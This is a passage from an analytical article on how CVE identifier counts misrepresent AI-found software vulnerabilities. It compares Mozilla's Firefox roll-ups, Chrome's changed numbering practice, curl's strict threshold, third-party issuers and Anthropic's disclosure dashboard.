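The 41 outside reports and the 41 identifiers in the Firefox 150 advisory are unrelated counts. The reports cover all of April's releases, while the identifiers are for Firefox 150 alone and include the three roll-ups.

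Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) credited AI with 271 of the 423 bugs. By Mozilla's breakdown, AI models found about 345, or a little over 80%. The higher total includes bugs fixed in other releases and bugs found with other models.

Few of these bugs are likely to be false alarms. Mozilla's pipeline tells a model that there is a bug in a particular file and asks it to find the bug and build a test case. The pipeline then runs the test and drops any suspected bug that the test doesn't reproduce. Mozilla removes duplicates, and its engineers assess and fix the rest. In the formula for the count, E is therefore probably small for Firefox, and p is 1 for the 271, since Mozilla had fixed them all and assigned them to identifiers by the release date. Nearly all of the distortion comes from k, the number of identifiers per numbered flaw. For the three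 roll-ups together, k is 3/316, or just under 0.01.

### Firefox 148: one identifier for each bug

In February the number of bugs had matched the number of identifiers. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic researchers spent two weeks searching Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. Claude reported its first flaw after 20 minutes. While the team was checking that flaw and sending it to Mozilla, Claude found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then encouraged the researchers to send everything in bulk, without checking each crash or being sure that it mattered for security.

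The Anthropic researchers scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and submitted 112 reports. According to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*, 22 of these were security bugs and the other 90 were not. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* said the 90 included crashes and logic errors. Mozilla gave each of the 22 security bugs its own identifier, and all of them credit the researchers "using Claude". The severity ratings The Hacker News (2026) reported for these bugs match those in the advisory.

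| | Firefox 148 | Firefox 150 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Who ran it | Anthropic researchers | Mozilla staff |
| Security bugs fixed | 22 | 271 |
| Rated high | 14 (64%) | 180 (66%) |
| Rated moderate | 7 (32%) | 80 (30%) |
| Rated low | 1 (5%) | 11 (4%) |
| Identifiers covering these bugs | 22 | 3, shared with 45 other bugs |
| Identifiers crediting Claude for these bugs | 22 | 0 |

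The newer model found 271 bugs, about 12 times the previous 22, but the number of CVE identifiers fell from 22 to three, about a seventh as many.

The last row needs explanation because the Firefox 150 advisory does credit Claude on three identifiers: CVE-2026-6746, CVE-2026-6757 and CVE-2026-6758. Mozilla says Anthropic's researchers reported these bugs a couple of months earlier, separately from the work with Mythos Preview. The number of roll-ups is also three, but this is a coincidence. Someone who searched the advisory for Claude's name would find three bugs, none of which should be attributed to the Mythos work.

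The factor of 12 isn't a clean measure of the model's improvement either. Opus 4.6 found more than 22 bugs in Firefox. After the first reports, Mozilla's staff built their own system around the same model, and Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026) mentions "dozens of additional vulnerabilities" fixed in later updates. Mozilla found these internally, so most presumably went into roll-ups. Mozilla credits the jump to both more capable models and much better methods of directing them. Its staff also had months to work on the system, while the Anthropic team's search lasted two weeks.

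Davi Ottenheimer, president of the security consultancy flyingpenguin, complained that Mozilla had never shown what Mythos Preview could find that cheaper models could not. According to Security Boulevard, he ran two of Anthropic's cheaper models in his own system and reported finding eight vulnerabilities, two of which matched bugs Mythos had found, in two minutes for 75 cents. Two matches are little evidence about the other 269 bugs, but he is right that the comparison is missing. Mozilla found about 37 bugs with other models in the same pipeline in April, but it hasn't said how much computing time each model received.

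The 271 bugs are entries in Mozilla's bug tracker, and an entry may not correspond exactly to what the CVE rules call an independently fixable vulnerability. For example, Mozilla mentions "several" high-rated issues in the XSLT code alone. If some of these share a cause, a strict issuer might assign them fewer CVE identifiers than they have tracker entries. The total could then be somewhat lower than 271, but it would still be far above three.

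### The route of the report

Firefox 150 comes close to a controlled comparison because, in the same release, Mozilla assigned CVE identifiers to two sets of bugs found with Claude. Anthropic's researchers reported three bugs, and Mozilla gave them three identifiers, "as per our normal process". Mozilla's own staff found 271, which Mozilla grouped under shared identifiers.

Severity can't explain the difference. At release, the advisory had 38 identifiers for individually reported bugs, of which Mozilla rated nine (24%) high, 18 moderate and 11 low. The low-rated bugs included minor crashes in audio and video playback. Mythos Preview had found 180 high-rated bugs, 66% of its total, but these shared three identifiers with all the remaining bugs.

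The number of identifiers credited to Claude depends on who runs the model, even when the code, the bugs and the model are the same. If Anthropic's researchers had run Mythos Preview themselves and reported the same 271 bugs to Mozilla, each bug would have received its own identifier credited to Claude under the normal process. That would be more than five times as many identifiers as the whole Firefox 148 advisory contained. If Mozilla's staff, rather than Anthropic's, had run Opus 4.6 in January, the 22 identifiers credited to Claude would not exist.

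Mozilla makes exceptions. It later added two identifiers to the Firefox 150 advisory, CVE-2026-7321 and CVE-2026-8091, each for a single bug that its own fuzzing team had found. The advisory gives no reason for treating them separately.

Mozilla has long published the vulnerabilities it finds internally, and people have long argued about the resulting numbers. In 2009 the security company Secunia reported 115 vulnerabilities for Firefox in 2008, compared with 31 for Internet Explorer and 32 for Safari. Replying for Mozilla in *Beware the Security Metric*, Adamski (2009) said that Mozilla disclosed every security issue it fixed, while other makers disclosed only what outsiders had reported. He called a direct comparison "meaningless". Mozilla defends its roll-ups similarly today, arguing that they are more transparent than assigning no identifiers to internal finds, as some browser makers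 do.

Other issuers read the same CVE rules more strictly. In January 2026 GitHub, which is also a CNA, rejected a request because a single advisory described more than one vulnerability (Lutra Security, *CVE-2026-24402 REJECTED*, 2026). It told the requester to split the advisory or argue that the flaws weren't independently fixable. The counting provisions GitHub cited are only recommendations, so Mozilla can bundle 316 bugs without breaking a rule.

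The change from "should" to "must" that the CVE Board discussed in September 2026 would remove that freedom. Mozilla might then assign an identifier to each internal bug, and a release like Firefox 150 would add more than 300 identifiers instead of three. Or it might stop assigning identifiers to many internal finds, as other makers do, and the count would fall slightly. Either way, a chart of Firefox identifiers over time would have a break unrelated to the number of bugs found.

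### The early press reading and Mozilla's correction

For about two weeks, Mozilla did not publicly explain how the figure of 271 bugs related to an advisory with three Claude credits. In *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities*, SecurityWeek inferred that many of the bugs were probably minor or not serious enough to get a public identifier, and suggested that they might be general hardening work or bugs in code that attackers couldn't exploit.

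Mozilla's explanation in May showed that this guess was wrong for Firefox. Two-thirds of the bugs had a high rating, and all of them had an identifier, which they shared with many others. The guess was sensible, since a threshold is the usual reason a bug has no identifier.

*Mythos Mystery in Mozilla Numbers*, a post on Ottenheimer's blog flyingpenguin, considered whether the AI-found bugs were in Mozilla's roll-ups and wrongly rejected the idea. It noted that Mozilla often uses roll-ups for bugs that automated tools find, but argued that Anthropic's name would then appear on them, and the roll-ups credited only Mozilla's engineers and its fuzzing team. Mozilla credits whoever reported a bug, not the model that found it, and its own staff had reported these. A reader soon posted a comment quoting a Mozilla developer, who said that internally found bugs went into roll-ups and so didn't carry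 Anthropic's name.

The same post used the two releases to calculate how many reports each model needed per identifier. Opus 4.6 had 112 reports and 22 identifiers, a ratio of about 5 to 1. Mythos Preview had 271 bugs and three identifiers, a ratio of 90 to 1. The post concluded that either the yield had fallen by a factor of 18 or Mozilla had changed what it was counting. The arithmetic is correct, but the ratios aren't comparable. The 112 were unfiltered reports, most of which had no bearing on security, while the 271 were bugs that Mozilla had already confirmed as security problems. The three identifiers belonged to older reports. In both releases, Mozilla put every confirmed security bug under an identifier, and only the number of bugs per identifier changed.

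The post was right, though, that readers couldn't reconcile the two documents from what Mozilla had published that day. Mozilla compared the 271 with the 22 from Firefox 148 in its announcement, but didn't mention that only the 22 matched the number of identifiers.

The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* correctly explained that Mozilla had grouped many of the bugs under roll-ups. However, it attributed the Opus 4.6 scan to Firefox's own security team instead of Anthropic's researchers. Without knowing that Anthropic's researchers did the scan, a reader can't see why the earlier bugs had separate identifiers.

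### What a "high" rating means at Mozilla

Mozilla's ratings indicate how urgently a bug needs fixing. High-rated bugs can be triggered by normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page. Moderate-rated bugs also require the victim to take unusual and complex steps. Low-rated bugs are annoying but far from harmful, such as a crash that an attacker can't use. Mozilla reserves "critical" for bugs that would otherwise be rated high but are already public or known to have been used in attacks. None of the 271 was rated critical, so Mozilla evidently knew of no attacks that used them.

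When Mozilla's engineers rate a bug high, they generally haven't tried to build a working attack. They look at the type of crash, such as a program reading past the end of its memory, and assume that an attacker could exploit it with enough effort. Mozilla says this avoids wrongly dismissing dangerous bugs and leaves more time for finding and fixing others. The policy is sensible for a browser maker, but the figure of 180 may include bugs that look dangerous but that nobody could ever exploit.

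Even an exploitable bug is usually not enough to take over Firefox. The browser runs each site's code in a sandbox, a restricted process that can do little to the rest of the computer, so an attacker has to combine several flaws. Some of the reports that Mozilla opened describe ways out of the sandbox for an attacker who already controls the process inside it. To test such bugs, Mozilla lets the model change Firefox's source code, as long as the changed code runs only in the sandbox.

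Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, called the 271 bugs "zero-days", a stronger term than Mozilla had used. One of his readers objected that most of them weren't zero-days. Whether they were depends largely on the definition. Ben Asher and colleagues use the term for any flaw that the maintainers don't yet know about, which would cover every new find until someone reports it. Many people reserve it for flaws that attackers can use, or are already using, before a fix exists, and Mozilla's ratings don't establish that the bugs meet this definition.

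The best evidence on exploitation concerns the older model, Opus 4.6. Ben Asher and colleagues gave it the flaws they had sent to Mozilla and asked it to turn them into attacks that could read and write files on the target computer. In several hundred runs costing about $4,000, it succeeded with two flaws. Both attacks worked only in a test version of the browser that lacked the sandbox and some other defences.

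## Chrome, curl and third-party issuers: how the threshold differs

*The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) compares the identifiers that large suppliers had received by May 2026 with those from the same part of 2025. Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and issues identifiers itself.

| Supplier or issuer | Rise in identifiers over a year |
| --- | --- |
| Chrome | 563% |
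| GitHub, as issuer for open-source projects | 476% |
| VMware | 181% |
| Apache | 170% |
| Mozilla | 157% |
| HPE | 132% |
| F5 | 114% |
| Palo Alto Networks | 37% |

Garrity thinks the rises are consistent with wider use of AI to find flaws, but warns that AI can't explain all of them. The rises are also a poor guide to who found the most flaws. Mozilla fixed at least 14 times as many security bugs in April 2026 as in a typical month of 2025, but its CVE count for the year to date had grown only about 2.6 times because most of the new bugs went into roll-ups. Chrome's 563% rise may instead overstate the increase in bugs found. If Google used to leave the bugs it found itself without CVEs and then began to assign them, that change would account for part of the rise.

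### Chrome before and after late 2025

Google publishes a note with each update to Chrome's Stable channel, the version most people use. The note gives the total number of security fixes, then lists individual flaws with their CVE identifiers and who reported them. For much of 2025, the notes ended with an entry called "Various fixes from internal audits, fuzzing and other initiatives", which had a number in Google's bug tracker but no CVE identifier.

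In April 2025, Google (2025) announced an update with a single security fix, and the single fix was this entry. In May, Google (2025) announced two fixes, one with an identifier and one that was again the catch-all entry. The pattern lasted into the autumn:

| Chrome release | Fixes announced | Identifiers listed | Catch-all entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 update | 1 | 0 | yes |
| May 2025 update | 2 | 1 | yes |
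| Chrome 141, September 2025 | 21 | 12 | yes |
| Chrome 142, October 2025 | 26 | 25 | yes |
| Chrome 143, early December 2025 | 13 | 13 | apparently not |
| 16 December 2025 update | 2 | 2 | no |

Internally found bugs usually went without identifiers, but Google made an exception for those found by Big Sleep, an AI agent that its Chrome, DeepMind and Project Zero teams had developed to look for vulnerabilities. Google (2025) credited Big Sleep with two of the 12 identifiers in Chrome 141, and Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2025) credited it with four of the 25 in Chrome 142. A bug that an ordinary fuzzer found in the same code would probably have been included in the catch-all entry without its own identifier. Chrome's identifiers in 2025 therefore overstated AI's share of Google's internal bug-finding.

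Google's practice seems to have changed in late 2025, shortly before the year in which the count rose sharply. For Chrome 143, Google (2025) listed three flaws as "Reported by Chrome", each with its own identifier. The team had known about one of them since July 2024, or for 16 months. Two weeks after that release, Google published a note without the catch-all entry. In January 2026, the note for Chrome 144, which FreeBSD reproduced, listed CVE-2026-0900 as "Reported by Google".

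Google doesn't appear to have announced the change when it made it. Jasika Bawa's quarterly reports for the Chrome security team, *Q4 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* and *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security*, don't mention it. Google was revising its records at the time, though, and in November 2025 it added five missing identifiers to the note for Chrome 142 and two to the note for Chrome 136, which was almost seven months old. Outside researchers had found all seven flaws, so these corrections weren't part of the new treatment of internal finds, but Google was evidently checking which fixes lacked a record. It didn't state the policy clearly until 30 July 2026, when the Chrome security team wrote in *Stronger with every update* that it publicly discloses every security bug that reaches Stable, whether its own staff or an outsider found it.

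### How much of the 563% is bookkeeping

A 563% rise means Chrome had about 6.6 times as many identifiers as a year earlier. If the change in practice explained the whole rise, Google must have left more than five bugs unnumbered in early 2025 for each one it numbered.

Chrome's announced totals suggest that far fewer fixes went without identifiers. SecurityWeek's *Chrome 134, Firefox 136 Patch High-Severity Vulnerabilities* reported 14 security fixes for Chrome 134 in March 2025, nine for flaws that outside researchers had found. If the other five had no identifiers and that release was typical, numbering every fix would have raised the 2025 count by a factor of 14/9, or about 1.6. The number of Chrome identifiers would then have grown 4.3-fold instead of 6.6-fold. Using Chrome 141's ratio of 21 fixes to 12 identifiers gives 3.8-fold growth.

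The announced totals behind this estimate may hide a larger number of internal finds, because the catch-all entry in the May update and in Chrome 142 counted as one fix however many repairs it covered. A very large number is unlikely, though. If Google had been grouping dozens of bugs per release into one entry, the first releases after the change should have been much bigger than the ones before it. Instead, Chrome 143 had 13 fixes and Chrome 144 had 10, both fewer than Chrome 141.

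According to SecurityWeek's *Google’s Surge in Chrome Vulnerability Discoveries Likely Driven by AI*, Google credited itself with only a handful of flaws in each set of notes from late March and early April 2026. The number was 16 on 15 April, 21 on 28 April and 100 on 5 May. The numbering rule changed in December, months before this surge, so it can't explain the surge by itself. Google may have dropped the catch-all entry in December but kept leaving some internal fixes unnumbered until spring, in which case the rule would explain more of the increase. On the available figures, though, the change in practice probably multiplied the count by roughly 1.6 to 1.75, and a real increase in fixed flaws multiplied it by about four.

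The change also mattered because without it the count would have left out most of the new discoveries. Security Boulevard's *Google Patches 429 Chrome Vulnerabilities in Major Browser Update* (2026) reports 127 fixes in Chrome 148, released on 5 May. Google had found 100 of them, so outsiders presumably reported the other 27. The following table compares that release with Chrome 134 under three assumptions about numbering.

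| Numbering practice | Chrome 134 (March 2025) | Chrome 148 (May 2026) | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| what Google did at the time | 9 | 127 | 14 times |
| every fix numbered in both | 14 | 127 | 9 times |
| only outside reports numbered in both | 9 | 27 | 3 times |

The last row is somewhat too strict, because Google would have assigned a CVE to anything credited to Big Sleep even under the old practice. Growth in the first row is higher than the 6.6 times for the year to date because Chrome 148 was exceptionally large for its time. Still, the rows differ by a factor of almost five for the same two sets of fixes.

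When Garrity wrote, nobody outside Google could say how much of the increase came from AI. In late July, SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace* reported that Google had confirmed AI as the cause. Google says it built a system around its Gemini models early in the year to search the whole Chrome codebase, and later extended it to use other companies' models. Chrome 149 and 150 together had 1,072 security fixes, more than the previous 23 major versions combined. Outsiders also reported more bugs, and by March Google had received more reports than in all of 2025.

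Google's new practice is a good one for anyone who wants to count flaws. It numbers internal and external finds alike and gives each its own identifier, so p and k in the formula are both close to 1 for bugs that reach users. Three gaps remain:

- Google's automated checks on new code stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities in May 2026 before they reached production. These have no identifiers, although one was critical.
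- The number comes late. Chromium's *Life of a Security Issue*, the procedure for the open-source project behind Chrome, has the security team assign an identifier when the fix ships to Stable. In Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) from July, several flaws that Google had found on 29 March received their identifiers four months later.
- The credit has become vaguer. Those entries name only "Google", whereas an outside researcher in the same note shares the credit with OpenAI's Codex Security, an AI tool. A reader who went on counting Big Sleep's name would miss any AI find that Google now credits to itself.

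### curl: one identifier from five "confirmed" flaws

The curl team also gives each vulnerability its own identifier, but it has a much higher threshold for accepting that something is a vulnerability. In May 2026 Stenberg described a report from an examination of curl by Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to Garrity, the curl security team's review found one valid vulnerability, which received an identifier, and the others were false positives or bugs with no effect on security.

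The model would have been credited with five vulnerabilities if findings were counted, but only one if CVE identifiers were. The second number is closer to the truth here because the people who know the code best had checked each claim. An issuer with a lower threshold, such as the kernel team, might also have assigned identifiers to the ordinary bugs, but no issuer should have assigned them to the false positives.

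Five reports are too few to judge the model, though people have quoted the result as a verdict on it. If each report had the same independent chance of being right, one success in five would be compatible with a chance anywhere between about 1% and 70%. Curl is also, according to Garrity, one of the most heavily audited and fuzzed codebases in existence, so it probably had few vulnerabilities left to find. Earlier AI tools had already led to hundreds of bug fixes in curl, most of which were unrelated to security and so do not appear in the CVE list.

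Curl became a CNA in January 2024, a month before the kernel did. The year before, an outsider had obtained an identifier for an old curl bug without anyone asking the curl team, which did not consider the bug a vulnerability. Stenberg wanted requests about curl to go to its maintainers. CNA status doesn't let curl veto identifiers, but in practice it makes bogus ones much harder to get.

The curl project will probably reject a doubtful bug report from an AI system, but the system may get a CVE identifier within days for the same kind of bug in a small web application, because there a third party decides whether to issue one.

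### Issuers that number other people's software

GitHub, which hosts a large part of the world's open-source projects, has been a CNA since 2019. A maintainer can publish a flaw on the site as a security advisory, which automatically gets a GHSA identifier, and can then ask GitHub for a CVE identifier. GitHub's staff check the request before assigning one. They have refused an advisory that bundled several flaws, but they mostly rely on the maintainer's judgement that the flaw is real. If the maintainer never asks, the flaw can remain a GHSA entry with no CVE identifier, and a CVE count will omit it even if an AI system found it.

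GitHub benefits from issuing CVE identifiers because it warns projects that depend on vulnerable packages, and good records make those warnings more useful. Asking GitHub for an identifier is far less trouble for maintainers than becoming a CNA, so many small projects that would once have fixed a flaw quietly now get an identifier for it.

GitHub attributes its 476% rise to a change in reporting across the whole ecosystem. Madison Oliver Ficorilli of GitHub, quoted by Garrity, says no reporter accounts for more than about 3% of the volume and no project for more than about 7%. Taken literally, those limits mean there were at least 34 reporters and 15 projects, though the true numbers are surely much higher. Ficorilli concludes that this "isn't one person or one tool". The figures support the claim that it isn't one person, but they can't rule out one tool, because hundreds of reporters could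 all have been using the same AI model.

VulDB, a commercial vulnerability database, lets anyone submit a flaw through its website and rewards submitters with points that give them more access to the database. If no other CNA covers the product, VulDB can assign the identifier itself. Many of its records cover home routers and the small sample applications that tutorial sites give away to students, and in many records VulDB reports that it contacted the vendor and got no answer. One such application may have the same mistake on a dozen pages and receive a separate identifier for each. That may be correct under the CVE rules, because a developer could fix the pages separately, but it means an automated tool can easily reach a large total on software that hardly anyone uses.

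In these cases, the identifier is also weaker evidence than one from Mozilla or curl, because the supplier hasn't confirmed the flaw. The only people who have looked at it may be the submitter and a VulDB moderator who doesn't know the product.

Three issuers, Patchstack, Wordfence and WPScan, specialise in WordPress, the software behind a large share of the world's websites. All three began issuing identifiers for it in 2021. WordPress has tens of thousands of plugins, most of them written by individuals or tiny companies that would never become CNAs. The three issuers accept reports from researchers, usually check that the flaw works, contact the plugin's author and publish a record. Patchstack and Wordfence also pay for reports.

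Third-party issuers often set a lower threshold than curl does. WPScan, for example, has assigned identifiers to many flaws it labels "Admin+", meaning the attacker must already be an administrator. On an ordinary WordPress site, an administrator can usually do the same damage without the flaw. Such flaws matter mainly on installations that host several sites and give their administrators fewer rights. Whether they deserve identifiers depends on how much weight an issuer gives to unusual setups, which is also what the kernel team and its critics disagree about.

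Patchstack and Wordfence sell protection for WordPress sites, and WPScan sells access to its vulnerability data, so a longer list, updated faster, makes each product more valuable. The flaws can still be real, but these issuers gain from assigning CVE identifiers to minor ones, whereas a supplier that does so for its own product gets extra work and some bad publicity.

Rewards also affect which flaws finders report. Naveen Sunkavally of the security company Horizon3.ai found a flaw in Apache ActiveMQ, CVE-2026-34197, with the help of Anthropic's Claude. Garrity quotes him as saying that what Claude finds often "doesn't quite rise to the level of a CVE I'd bother reporting". A researcher who earns money or points for each accepted report would have more reason to report such findings. Two people running the same model on the same code could therefore report different numbers of vulnerabilities,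 even before any issuer decides which ones get a CVE.

The entry of these issuers pushed up the global total. In 2024 and 2025, Patchstack, Wordfence and VulDB each issued thousands of identifiers, a volume comparable to the Linux kernel's. At the CVE Program's July forum, Jerry Gamblin said that growth in the number of CNAs had brought to light flaws that might previously have gone undocumented. This surely explains part of the increase, since plugin flaws existed before 2021 and private databases already listed many of them. But bounties also lead people to look for flaws they would otherwise have ignored, so some of the increase is new discovery. Yearly totals don't separate new discovery from better documentation.

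Having more issuers also creates more disagreement about who decides. In a survey at the forum, participants mentioned scope conflicts between vendors and CNAs, and extra work determining whether a finding qualifies for an identifier. Garrity writes that VulnCheck's reporting service received a flood of submissions that were mostly "slop" at first, and that their quality later improved noticeably while the volume stayed high. If an issuer's threshold stays the same, better submissions raise its CVE count even if the number of submissions doesn't change.

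### Flaws in cloud services

Suppliers can often leave a flaw in an online service without a CVE identifier, because customers have nothing to patch. For years Microsoft generally issued identifiers for flaws in its cloud services only when customers had to act. In June 2024 it announced that it would also issue them for critical cloud vulnerabilities that required no customer action.

Less severe cloud flaws can still go without CVE identifiers. Suppose an AI system found 40 flaws in Microsoft's cloud services, of which Microsoft rated four critical, and none required customers to act. Under the 2024 policy, the system would be guaranteed only four identifiers. Forty similar flaws in Windows, which customers do have to patch, could receive up to 40. According to Garrity, Microsoft now has its own AI tool for finding flaws and expects such work to scale, so this difference will affect how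 its results look to outsiders. A growing share of software runs only on its maker's servers, and an AI system that focused on such software could do a great deal of good while adding very few entries to the CVE list.

### The same 100 flaws under four policies

Suppose an AI system finds 100 flaws in one product, and engineers confirm that all are real, separately fixable vulnerabilities. The supplier's staff ran the system for 80 of them, and outside researchers ran it for the other 20. An attacker could do harm with 35 of the 100 under ordinary conditions, while the other 65 need some far-fetched combination of settings. There are no false alarms, so E in the formula is zero.

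| Policy | What gets a number | p | k | Identifiers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| one identifier each | all 100 flaws | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| one roll-up | all 100 flaws, together | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| none for internal finds | the 20 that outsiders reported | 0.2 | 1 | 20 |
| strict maintainer | the 35 that matter in ordinary use | 0.35 | 1 | 35 |

Suppose the supplier's staff switch to a better model the following year and find 180 flaws, while outsiders again report 20. The total doubles to 200, and the share that matters in ordinary use stays at 35%. The count rises from 100 to 200 with one identifier per flaw and from 35 to 70 with the strict maintainer, so both policies show the doubling. The roll-up policy gives one identifier each year, and the policy of not numbering internal finds gives 20 each year, so neither shows any improvement.

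A change of policy can also raise the count when the rate of discovery hasn't changed. If the supplier that had been leaving out internal finds began numbering everything in the second year, and the same model found another 100 flaws in the same proportions, the supplier's count would rise from 20 to 100, an increase of 400%.

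## Anthropic's disclosure dashboard: real flaws fixed without an identifier

Estimating p, the share of real flaws that have an identifier, requires a record of the flaws that lack one. Anthropic comes close to publishing such a record. Its public dashboard, launched on 22 May 2026, tracks the vulnerabilities its Claude models find in open-source software, from first suspicion to patch.

Coopersmith copied the opening figures to a security mailing list the day after the launch (*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 2026). Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026), the first of several audits for VulnCheck, adds some detail. The November figures are from Anthropic (2026).

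| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| reported to maintainers after an outside firm's check | 467 | 1,862 |
| reported to maintainers without that check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| patched | 97 | 629 |
| identifiers | 88 of the 97 patched flaws had at least one | 733 (230 CVE and 503 GHSA) |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude has produced, before anyone has looked at it. Six outside security firms try to reproduce the candidates. By 2 November they had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 as valid, or 94.2%. That rate can't be applied to the other 31,590, because Anthropic prioritizes candidates that look most serious.

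The flaws the firms confirmed had led to only 1,862 reports, about 4,100 fewer than the number confirmed. Other people had already reported some of the rest, but Anthropic says that many are real and still unreported because it and its partners lack the capacity. A flaw that no maintainer has heard of will rarely get an identifier, so most of the gap between confirmed flaws and identifiers arises before any issuer applies its threshold.

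### Why there are more identifiers than patches

In May, Anthropic counted patched flaws that had an identifier, so the figure could not exceed the number of patches. In November, it counted all identifiers assigned to its findings, whether or not a patch had shipped. The rise from 88 to 733 therefore reflects both real growth and a change of definition.

One flaw can also have several identifiers. The dashboard publishes some of them next to the finding they belong to, and on 2 November it listed 95 CVE and 63 GHSA identifiers. Matched by finding, these 158 identifiers belong to 98 findings, of which 55 had both kinds, 36 had only a CVE identifier and seven had only a GHSA identifier. Counting both kinds gives about 1.6 identifiers per finding, while counting only CVE identifiers gives 1.04 per finding that has one.

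It isn't exactly 1 because four findings have two CVE identifiers each. One of them describes an attack on the FreeBSD operating system that combines a bug in the terminal code with another in the memory code. A developer could fix either bug without the other, so two identifiers are correct, and Anthropic bundled two flaws into one finding. In a messier case, three findings in the remote-desktop program FreeRDP share three GHSA identifiers and have four CVE identifiers between them.

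The patched total also leaves out any flaw that was fixed before Anthropic reported it. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), an audit from September, found 18 such cases among the published findings. These flaws can add to the count of identifiers but not to the count of patches.

Most of the identifiers that Anthropic hasn't yet listed are GitHub's (440 GHSA, against 135 CVE). GitHub creates a GHSA identifier as soon as someone files a private vulnerability report, before the maintainer has judged it. If Anthropic and its partners file reports that way, some of the 503 may refer to flaws that no maintainer has accepted. Anthropic doesn't break down the 503.

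### Patched flaws with no CVE identifier

The November totals give a rough estimate of how many patched flaws a CVE count leaves out. They include 629 patched flaws and 230 CVE identifiers. If each identifier covers one finding, as all 95 published ones do, at least 399 of the patched flaws (63%) had no identifier. The true number should be higher, since some of the 230 identifiers presumably belong to unpatched flaws.

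However, Anthropic's tally may be missing some identifiers. In June, Garrity found that the dashboard gave a CVE identifier for only 14 of its published flaws, although all had one. By 9 November he had traced 442 CVE identifiers to Anthropic, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). His search also covered kernel commits and other advisories. Even if all 442 belonged to patched flaws on the dashboard, 187 patched flaws (30%) would still have no CVE identifier.

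Many of these flaws have a GHSA identifier, but in May, nine of the 97 patched flaws had neither a GHSA nor a CVE identifier. Anthropic explained that some maintainers had released a fix without publishing an advisory, a decision it leaves to them.

The curl project has published its individual decisions on a batch of such reports. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects whose maintainers sign up. It did so because its people had managed to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Maintainers who enrol get reports that no human has checked, according to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026).

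Curl enrolled, and on 5 November it received 45 reported vulnerabilities in one email. The scanner had rated one of them medium and 44 low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, described the verdicts:

| Curl's verdict | Reports |
| --- | --- |
| vulnerability, rated low | 5 |
| ordinary bug | 36 |
| not a bug | 3 |
| wrong, with a proposed fix that would have created the vulnerability | 1 |

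The scanner found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases, and curl had dealt with 30 of the 41 by 18 November. A CVE count would include at most five of the 41. Under a threshold as low as the kernel team's, some of the 36 ordinary bugs would probably have counted too.

Stenberg also writes that curl has been raising its requirements for the lowest severity level, so the same 45 reports might have produced more identifiers a year earlier. Some verdicts were still changing when VulnCheck looked, on or before 9 November. Curl had by then confirmed six of the 34 reports published so far, but Stenberg's final tally for all 45 was five.

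### The delay between finding and numbering

A flaw that will eventually get an identifier can stay out of the count for months. Anthropic first has to check it and report it. The maintainer then gets a private period to fix it, called the disclosure window, and Anthropic normally waits a while longer after the patch so that users can install it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened most of these periods for reports sent from 1 January 2027:

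| Period | Earlier reports | Reports from 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| disclosure window, high and critical flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| disclosure window, other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| disclosure window, flaws that attackers are using | 7 days | 7 days |
| wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| time before Anthropic brings in an outside coordinator if nobody replies | 30 days | 15 days |

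Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also allows a 14-day extension when a maintainer is making progress, and longer ones in unusual cases.

Until a finding's disclosure window closes, the dashboard's ledger shows little more than a hash, a short string computed from the report's text. Anyone can use the hash later to check that the published report is the one Anthropic committed to. The ledger adds the project's name and any identifiers only after the window has closed and the issuer has published the record. The hashes can't prove when Claude found a flaw, because the commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the hash.

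Suppose Anthropic reported a flaw on 1 June 2026 and the maintainer patched it on 20 August, 80 days later. If Anthropic then waited the full 45 days, it could publish the details on 4 October. Anthropic updates the dashboard in batches, and the next update was on 2 November. The identifier would have appeared there five months after the report, not counting any time the finding had waited for a reviewer. The CVE record itself could have been public since August, because the issuer doesn't have to wait for Anthropic.

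The new policy will distort comparisons over time. If Anthropic kept reporting serious flaws at a steady rate and every report ran to its deadline, the deadlines in the first three months of 2027 would cover five months of reports, with October to December 2026 on the old 90-day clock and January and February on the new 30-day clock. Publications would be two-thirds above the normal rate with no change in the number of discoveries.

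Anthropic hasn't always kept to its deadlines. In November it acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity reports were still unpublished after more than 90 days, and gave the maintainers another 30 days. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, pointed out that those flaws had already passed a deadline three times as long.

Anthropic shortened the windows because different models increasingly find the same bugs. This overlap also affects counts, because someone else may report a flaw and receive the credit while a finding waits. For example, Anthropic reported a real OpenSSL flaw, but AISLE had found and fixed it well before then, so the identifier counted toward AISLE's tally.

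### VulnCheck's audits

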